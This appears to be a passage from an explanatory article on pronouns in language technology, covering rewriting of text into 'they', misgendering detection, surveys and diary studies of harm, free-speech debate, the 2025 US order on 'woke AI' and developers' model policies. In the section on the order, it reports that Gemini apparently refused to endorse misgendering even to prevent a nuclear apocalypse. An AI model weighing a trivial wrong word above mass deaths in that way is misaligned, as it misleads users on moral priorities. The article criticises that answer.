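The researchers tested the placeholder on coreference resolution. A system trained on ordinary text had an F1 score of 80.6%. When they hid the pronouns only in the test data, the score fell to 59.4%, so the system had relied heavily on them. When they hid the pronouns in the training data too, the score rose to 76.4%. That is about four points below the original score, a small loss, particularly as they also hid words like *I* and *you*.

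But this experiment measured only how much the placeholder hurts performance. The texts came from OntoNotes, the mostly conventional collection that older systems were trained on when they learned to treat *they* as plural, so the result doesn't show how much the method helps with *xe*. The placeholder also removes a clue to who is meant when a text mentions two people with different pronouns.

A program that writes text has to turn the placeholder back into a word, so it still needs a record of each person's pronouns. The fourth design is the practical one for chatbots because a user can state the pronouns in the prompt. Adding examples to the prompt helped weaker models use them.

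### Rewriting text with *they*

Another approach is to change the text. A program that replaces *he* and *she* with singular *they* can give a writer a neutral version of a sentence or produce training text for a model.

Replacing gendered pronouns one by one isn't enough, because *her* can become *their* or *them* and some verbs have to change. Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *They, Them, Theirs*, first wrote rules for these changes. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, found the verbs that belonged to *he* or *she*. For ambiguous words like *her*, the researchers tried each replacement and kept the sentence with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2. They then applied the rules to 15 million Wikipedia sentences and trained a model on the results, so nobody had to write examples by hand.

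Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (2021), in *NeuTral Rewriter*, did much the same with 2.3 million sentences from Reddit. Both teams measured the word error rate:

word error rate = (words to replace, delete or insert) ÷ (words in the correct version)

The table gives this rate as a percentage for the original and rewritten sentences. The first row is from Sun and colleagues, and the others are from Vanmassenhove and colleagues.

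| Test sentences | Original | Rules | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, news, films and jokes | 12.40 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Sentences written for a bias test | 8.76 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Film and television subtitles | 14.09 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Reddit | 11.02 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

These rates are very low, but they are calculated over all words, including the many that needed no change. If sentences average 15 words and each error falls in a different sentence, a rate of 0.63% means that roughly one sentence in eleven contains an error.

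Verb agreement caused many of the mistakes. Sun and colleagues' rules produced "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark" because the parser missed the second verb, but their trained model got this sentence right. In the other study, the rules made 36 agreement errors across the three tests and the trained model made five. A model can do better than the rules that produced its training data, probably because the rules' mistakes are too irregular for it to learn.

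Larger models made similar mistakes. Rarrick and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo turned "Does she come here" into "Does they come here". It also changed "She saw her play" to "They saw themselves play", which means something different.

A sentence rewritten with gender-neutral pronouns can be grammatical but still unclear when it mentions two people, as in "They told them that they had won". Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by using only sentences about one person. The program Vanmassenhove and colleagues built can't rewrite one person's pronouns and leave another's alone, although they planned to add this feature.

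A program that rewrites text with gender-neutral pronouns will replace *he* even when it refers to a transgender man who has asked people to use *he*. Neutral rewriting works for "Every employee must bring his badge", where *his* refers to any employee. For a named person, a program should change the pronoun only if that person is known to use *they*.

### Training on the rewritten text

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'*, fine-tuned three models on text in which they had replaced gendered nouns with neutral ones, and *he* and *she* with *they*. The models then showed less gender stereotyping overall, and they produced less harmful text after prompts that mentioned men, women or LGBTQ people. The best amount of training differed between models.

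A later study, *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025), tested their versions of GPT-2. The models had learned to accept singular *they*, but as a side effect, they gave it a much higher probability than the other singular pronouns, even when an earlier word in the sentence identified the person as a man or a woman.

The same study found that masculine forms were still the most probable after neutral words, although the training was meant to prevent this. Because *they* was now the dominant singular pronoun, this preference probably appeared in other words, such as *men*. A model can therefore write *they* much more often and still default to masculine words when a person's gender is unspecified.

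Training on text that uses *he* and *she* for some people and *they* for others might avoid the first problem, because the model would have to learn when each pronoun fits. The attempt to give *xe* its own tokens had a similar drawback, since some versions of the model got worse at handling *he* and *she*.

Grammar correctors handled singular *they* better after training on more examples of it. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) used a score that penalises wrong corrections more than missed ones. Before the extra training, a corrector scored 9.54 points lower on text with singular *they* than on the original version. Typical mistakes were changing references to one person into plurals and changing *themself* to *themselves*. Adding *they* sentences to the training data raised the score on such text by 3.84 points in one version of the corrector and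 4.39 in another. On the original text, one version lost 0.62 points and the other lost nothing.

### Finding and correcting misgendering

A developer can check a model's output for misgendering instead of retraining the model. For *MisgenderMender*, Hossain, Dev and Singh (2024) surveyed 33 American adults who were not cisgender or had changed the gendered words they used for themselves. More than three-quarters wanted software to detect misgendering. About two-thirds wanted it to correct AI-generated text, news and biographies automatically, but only half wanted this on social media. Some respondents thought that editing people's posts would restrict free speech, or make someone who misgenders others on purpose look like an ally.

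The researchers then collected 3,790 texts about 30 transgender and non-binary public figures, some from social media posts and comments and others written by language models. A program had to check all the texts and correct those written by language models. For each text, GPT-4 received a profile listing the person's gender, pronouns and any former name.

GPT-4 had an F1 score of 85.3% on YouTube comments, 62.6% on posts from X and 55.9% on text generated by language models. It had trouble with quotations and with working out whom a pronoun referred to. For example, one post about the actor Ezra Miller, who uses neutral pronouns, contained a *she* that referred to someone else. Human labellers had made this mistake too, so the researchers had to rewrite the labelling instructions.

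GPT-4 was much better at correcting misgendering than at detecting it. It fixed the misgendering in 97% of its edits and made unnecessary changes in 4.6%. But it can correct only what it detects. The set included 263 model-written texts with misgendering, and GPT-4's F1 score of 55.9% for detection could mean that it found 147 of them, missed 116 and wrongly flagged 116 other texts. If it then fixed 97% of the 147, it would have corrected about 54% of the 263. Newer models would probably do better, but most of these texts were single sentences, and longer texts may be harder because they mention more people.

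Even a better model would still need profiles. Survey respondents worried that a database of people's genders could leak or help someone find people to target. Corrections can also reveal private information. If an email program changes *she* to *they* in a job reference, the employer may learn that the applicant is non-binary. Some respondents wanted corrections in academic citations but not in material for job applications. Others used neopronouns among LGBTQ people and *they* elsewhere.

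Hossain and colleagues avoided the privacy problem by studying only public figures who had been open about their gender. For everyone else, they recommend using only information that people have agreed to share for this purpose and letting them change it or opt out at any time. A useful system would also need separate settings for different situations, which would make it more work to set up.

### How often researchers build remedies

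Most research in this area measures problems rather than fixing them. Of the 86 papers Weber and colleagues reviewed, only two focused on reducing bias in language models. One method finds words that make a text less respectful and has a model rephrase the text. The other fine-tunes a model on sentences that reverse stereotypes.

The figure of two leaves out some remedies because the review puts rewriting programs and better training data for coreference in other categories. The review also excludes papers that don't explicitly mention queer people, so it may miss work described only as gender-neutral. Still, Weber and colleagues describe a familiar pattern in which researchers find a bias in an existing model and propose a fix that developers rarely adopt.

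The people affected seldom take part in this research. Of the 15 papers on classifying text, which includes detecting hate speech, three involved queer people. The review mentions a better example from translation, where researchers held a workshop to ask intersex and non-binary representatives how they wanted translators to refer to them. Asking people at this stage can change the remedy, as it did when survey respondents told Hossain and colleagues that they didn't want software to edit social media posts.

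Weber and colleagues also point out that some people don't want software to classify them at all. Adding more categories won't help them. Developers can make the gender question optional and ensure the software works without an answer, for instance by using the person's name. They also shouldn't fill in a missing answer later by guessing from the person's first name.

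## How harmful is misgendering by a machine, and who sets the rules?

How much effort developers should put into these remedies depends partly on how much harm the errors do. Several studies link misgendering by other people to distress, though they can't firmly show that it causes the distress. No published study appears to have measured the effects of misgendering by a machine. Governments, companies and campaigners are already arguing about what models should write.

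### What non-binary people said about language technology

*Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 19 non-binary people. All were familiar with AI, all but two were white, and most lived in the United States. They tried out a program that finds names in text, a coreference system and Google Translate. Sixteen of the 19 said that each of the first two could have an undesirable outcome for non-binary people, and 17 said the same of Google Translate.

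They then rated how severe the harm could be, from 1 (no impact on lives) to 5 (significantly hinders lives). They gave one rating for harm to how people are represented and another for the loss of services or opportunities. The table shows how many chose 4 or 5.

| Software | Harm to representation | Loss of a service or opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Name finder | 4 of 17 | 6 of 16 |
| Coreference system | 9 of 17 | 7 of 14 |
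| Machine translation | 11 of 17 | 8 of 15 |

These numbers are too small to rank the three kinds of software. Respondents mentioned misgendering for all three, even though Dev and colleagues avoided suggesting examples of harm. But the questions were about what could go wrong, so the ratings combine harms people had experienced with harms they imagined. Dev and colleagues describe the survey as a first attempt and say that the sample limits what they can conclude.

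The answers describe several harms, including insult and erasure from data. One respondent pointed out that *kathoey*, an accepted word for transgender people in Thailand, translates into English as "ladyboy", which the respondent would find extremely offensive. The name finder didn't recognise "A Boyd" as a person, but some non-binary people choose a single letter as their first name. A database of famous people compiled with such a program would leave them out.

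The third is losing a service. An employer that scans CVs with the same program might discard an application because it seems to have no name on it. One respondent imagined a lease automatically filled in with *he* or *she* for a tenant who uses *they*, who would then have to sign an incorrect document or lose the home.

Each of these harms needs its own kind of evidence. To measure insult, researchers have to ask people how they feel. Erasure can happen without the person knowing, but anyone with the data can check for it, as researchers did with the tools that infer gender from names. Losing a service can hurt someone who doesn't care about pronouns, and the best evidence would be records of rejected applications. The respondents described plausible ways this could happen, not documented cases. When researchers had models make decisions about people, several of the models favoured non-binary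 people over men.

### Does misgendering cause distress?

One-off surveys of transgender people have linked misgendering to more negative feelings and a stronger sense of stigma, but they can't show which came first. Someone who is already depressed may notice or remember more slights, and someone whom strangers often misgender may have other difficulties that contribute to these feelings.

Diary studies give better evidence because they can compare the same person's good and bad days. In *Frequency and mental health consequences of microaggressions experienced in the day-to-day lives* (2024), Doyle, Georgiev and colleagues asked 39 transgender and non-binary people in the United Kingdom to complete a survey every evening for ten days. Most were white, and most were non-binary. Each evening they ticked which of 13 slights they had experienced and rated their mood, self-esteem and gender dysphoria,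 which is distress about a mismatch between a person's gender and their body or how others see them.

Wrong pronouns made up 167 of the 246 slights. They occurred on 34% of days and happened to 72% of the participants at least once. People reported more dysphoria on days when they reported more misuse of their pronouns than usual. The checklist had two items about pronouns, and each item ticked was associated with a rise in dysphoria of about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Pronoun misuse had no clear link with that day's depression, anxiety or self-esteem.

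This result is suggestive but not strong. Doyle and colleagues tested five types of slight against four outcomes, for a total of 20 same-day comparisons. Two reached the usual threshold for significance, and about one would be expected to by chance. When they combined all the slights, they found no significant effect on the same day or the next. People who experienced more slights over the whole ten days did have worse mental health, but another difference between people, such as how often strangers take them for cisgender, could explain that.

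Puckett, Dyar and colleagues (2023), in *Daily experiences of minority stress and mental health*, followed 167 people for 56 days. When others had failed to affirm a participant's gender, the participant tended to feel worse the next day and to have more symptoms of anxiety and depression the next week. That order makes it less likely that low mood alone led participants to report these experiences. It still doesn't prove that the experiences caused the symptoms, because a stressful week with relatives could bring both wrong pronouns and other troubles. The study's measure of non-affirmation also covers more than pronouns.

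Together, the studies make it likely that misgendering by other people causes some distress, at least in the short term. They are much weaker evidence of how much distress a single wrong pronoun causes. Doyle and colleagues suggest that the effect of one slight passes quickly but the damage builds up over months or years, which a ten-day study can't test.

### When a machine does it

Much of the writing on software relies on this research about people. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), for example, argues that a program that misreads transgender people's gender causes far more than an accuracy problem, and it cites studies of misgendering by humans as support. The paper may well be right, but a program's mistake differs from a person's in ways that could make it hurt more or less.

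*Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020) cites a study which found that misgendering by a program that guesses gender from faces is worse than misgendering by a person. The paper gives two reasons: users often can't correct the program, and a computer's verdict can seem objective and final. The first reason applies less to a chatbot, since a user can type a correction, but it applies fully to a program that writes about someone who never sees the result.

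A machine's mistake might also hurt less than a person's, because a machine has no contempt for anyone. A wrong pronoun from a parent can mean that the parent rejects the person's identity, while one from a translation program may mean only that the program translates Finnish poorly. People who know this may shrug off the error, but others may take it as one more sign that the world has no place for them.

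The closest direct evidence comes from people's own accounts. Hossain and colleagues surveyed 33 people for *MisgenderMender*. About a quarter had experienced misgendering in AI-generated text, and most had experienced it on social media, but these figures don't measure how it affected them. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, participants who were not cisgender read ChatGPT's writing about non-binary people and reacted with frustration and sometimes outrage, calling it condescending and stereotypical. ChatGPT used *they* throughout, so the participants objected mainly to how it portrayed people.

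An experiment could test whether misgendering hurts and whether it matters if a person or a program does it. Researchers could ask volunteers for a few facts about themselves, then measure their mood before and after they read a short biography based on those facts. The researchers would choose at random whether each biography used the right pronoun or a wrong one, and whether they credited it to a person or a program. The volunteers would need to know beforehand that the text might misgender them, which could soften the effect. A few minutes of reading also wouldn't show what years of such mistakes do.

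In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ, about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Some LGBTQ participants thought that chatbots might be less biased than people they knew offline. For someone with unsupportive relatives, a chatbot that occasionally gets a pronoun wrong may still be the best support available.

On average, though, LGBTQ participants were about 8.5 percentage points less likely than other participants to have used a chatbot in a given situation. The comparison group had only 13 people, so the size of that gap is very uncertain. Transgender participants also felt less positive about chatbots than everyone else. Participants gave privacy, flattery and the effects of chatbots on their thinking as reasons for their reluctance, so the gap in use isn't evidence that misgendering drives people away.

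### Respect and compelled speech

One position is that a model should use a person's declared pronouns as a matter of ordinary respect. The fullest defence of the underlying idea is *Misgendering* (McNamarah, 2021), which concerns people and the law and answers four common objections.

McNamarah argues that misgendering is the latest of several practices that mark someone as inferior. White Americans used to address Black adults by their first names only, for example, and people still leave out women's professional titles or deliberately mangle foreign names. On this view, transgender and non-binary people who ask for the right pronoun want the courtesy that others already receive, not the special rights that critics accuse them of demanding.

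A word can be offensive without being a slur, although critics also say that words like *he* and *Mr* can't be offensive because they aren't slurs. *Boy* isn't a slur, but it is plainly an insult when a police officer uses it to a middle-aged Black man. McNamarah uses interviews, medical literature and social science to answer the objection that pronouns are just words and the harm is trivial, describing harms that range from embarrassment to the exposure of someone's private history.

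The last objection is that rules against misgendering violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech. McNamarah argues that such rules narrowly target harassment at work, that the government has a compelling interest in preventing discrimination, and that using a pronoun doesn't force anyone to express an ideology or change their main message.

Opponents reject this last claim. Someone who believes that women are adult human females may feel that it is false to call a transgender woman *she*. For that person, the pronoun itself conveys a message, and an employer or state that requires it is imposing one side of a dispute about what gender is. McNamarah lists the law professor Eugene Volokh among the critics who see such requirements as coercive or unconstitutional. American courts haven't simply adopted McNamarah's view. One of McNamarah's examples draws on a professor at Shawnee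 State University in Ohio who refused to use a student's pronouns. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed the professor's free-speech claim to go ahead.

Neither position fully applies to software. McNamarah's history is about people expressing contempt, which a model can't do. But McNamarah also separates intentional misgendering from accidental and negligent misgendering. A developer who knows that a product gets *xe* wrong and does nothing looks at least negligent, and one who trained a model to ignore declared pronouns would be acting intentionally.

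The free-speech objection is also weaker against a model, because a model has no conscience to violate. A company that has its chatbot use declared pronouns compels nobody. Compulsion becomes an issue if a government orders the company to adopt that rule or the opposite one, or if a writing assistant changes a user's words without asking. Some of the people most exposed to misgendering share the worry about unrequested changes. In Hossain and colleagues' survey, some respondents wanted software only to flag misgendering, so that they could read the original and judge it for themselves. Others wanted it to hide misgendering meant as a political statement and correct the rest, which would require software to judge a writer's intentions.

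### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government has entered the dispute as a buyer of language models. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and they must be neutral, meaning that they don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order lists the incorporation of "transgenderism" as part of DEI.

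Its opening section gives three examples of bias. The last describes an AI model saying that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. According to the technology site Gizmodo, this seems to refer to Google's Gemini, which people had asked whether it would be right to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former Olympic athlete, to prevent one.

Gemini's answer was bad, since almost any moral view would put preventing millions of deaths ahead of avoiding one wrong word. But the example is about how a model weighs misgendering against an absurdly large disaster, and it gives no reason to use the wrong pronoun in an email. A model can reliably call Jenner *she* and still say that misgendering her would be justified to stop a war.

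The order's requirements don't mention pronouns, and they leave developers a good deal of room. The rule against building in ideological judgments exempts those that the user prompts or can readily see. If a federal employee tells a chatbot that a colleague uses *they*, and it writes *they*, the user has prompted the choice. The order also tells officials to let companies meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their judgments, for instance by publishing the instructions they give a model. A company could therefore argue that it complies if it discloses that its model uses declared pronouns.

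On a natural reading, the order permits a model to follow declared pronouns. An agency could argue the opposite, because the order treats "transgenderism" as part of a destructive ideology and the same administration allows only two options for sex on federal forms. A cautious supplier might therefore still avoid the subject.

The details came in the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum of 11 December. It repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI" from the second, and it doesn't mention pronouns or gender either. Agencies must ask suppliers for four things:

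- a policy on acceptable use
- documentation of the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

Agencies may ask for more, such as the results of bias tests that compare a model's answers to paired political questions. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the supplier then pays for removing the model.

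The memorandum gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists it as in force, and it will expire on 11 December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) made the requirements mandatory for its own purchasing in May, through a letter that stays in effect until withdrawn. The rules cover government purchases, and the order says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. However, companies that sell the same model to everyone may find it easier to follow one set of rules.

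Enforcement may be light. Hickok (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, criticises the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A supplier that chooses its own bias test can pick one that omits pronouns, or one that counts any use of *xe* as political.

### Developers and campaigners

For most users, the rules that matter are those companies write for their own models. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude by default to give balanced information on contested questions, to choose neutral over loaded wording, and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. OpenAI similarly asks its models, in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, to take an objective point of view by default and to describe significant views fairly, especially those with reliable evidence behind them.

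These rules are sensible for a question such as whether sex is binary, but they don't settle which pronoun to write, because people disagree about which wording is neutral. Many readers see *she* as the neutral choice for a transgender woman who uses it, while others see it as taking her side.

LGBTQ organisations want more than neutrality. GLAAD, a large American advocacy group, said in a 2026 report quoted by Hobbs and colleagues that AI could benefit LGBTQ people but also exposes them to particular harms through the way companies design and use it. In *AI was set up to fail LGBTQIA+ people* (2026), QueerAF criticises chatbots for reducing a varied community to a "neutral middle" and presenting its perspectives alongside hostile ones. It quotes the anthropologist Mary L. Gray, who says the underlying problem is who defines the categories and decides which mistakes are acceptable.

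Conservative critics see such demands as a request for favouritism. Segrest (2026) makes this accusation in the title of a Daily Caller News Foundation article, *Promoters of homosexuality insist AI censor ‘homophobia’ but allow ‘gay’ expression*. The article's summary line also mocks a warning against conflating "woman" with "estrogen".

The charge of a double standard is partly fair. Deleting a harmless sentence because it contains *lesbian* is an error, and fixing it favours nobody. Deciding what counts as homophobia is harder. A model that refuses to write insults about gay people can still explain a religious objection to same-sex marriage, and a rule that blocked both would suppress a view that many people hold. Gray asks who defines the categories, and conservatives could ask the same question just as reasonably.

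### Using a pronoun without taking a side

Much of this conflict would ease if a model could use someone's pronouns without endorsing a theory of gender. People often do something similar, as when an atheist calls a priest "Father" without accepting the priest's theology. A model could likewise write a biography of Alex using *xe* and, when a user asks whether there are more than two genders, explain what each side believes and why.

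The distinction works best when users write about themselves. A chatbot addresses its user as *you*, so it needs their other pronouns only for texts such as a cover letter or a biography. If a user asks for *xe* in their own biography, using another pronoun would be bad service, whatever the developer thinks about gender. A user who rejects neopronouns loses nothing when someone else's biography contains one.

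Choosing a pronoun becomes harder when the text is about another person. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a news story about a transgender woman and wants the model to call her *he*. The model can't satisfy both the user's wishes and hers. Repeating her name would avoid the pronoun, but it would sound strange over several pages, and both she and the user might notice. Calling everyone *they* wouldn't be neutral either, since it misgenders people who have asked for *he* or *she*.

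The purpose of the text helps decide some of these cases. If the user wants a spelling check on their opinion article against gender self-identification, the model can leave the pronouns alone, because the article is the user's own speech. If the user wants a factual summary, the model has to choose, and the person's declared pronoun is the better default. If other articles use that pronoun, most readers need it to recognise who is meant. Using it also avoids a possible insult and puts little burden on anyone else. Someone who thinks pronouns state a person's sex will still disagree with this choice.

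The distinction no longer helps when a user asks directly whether a transgender woman is a woman. Using a pronoun can pass as courtesy, but answering either "yes" or "no" takes a side in the dispute. A model can say that the answer depends on whether "woman" refers to sex or to social gender, and describe the case for each meaning. In a medical or legal setting, it can often answer a narrower question, such as which screening tests a patient needs or what sex a passport records.
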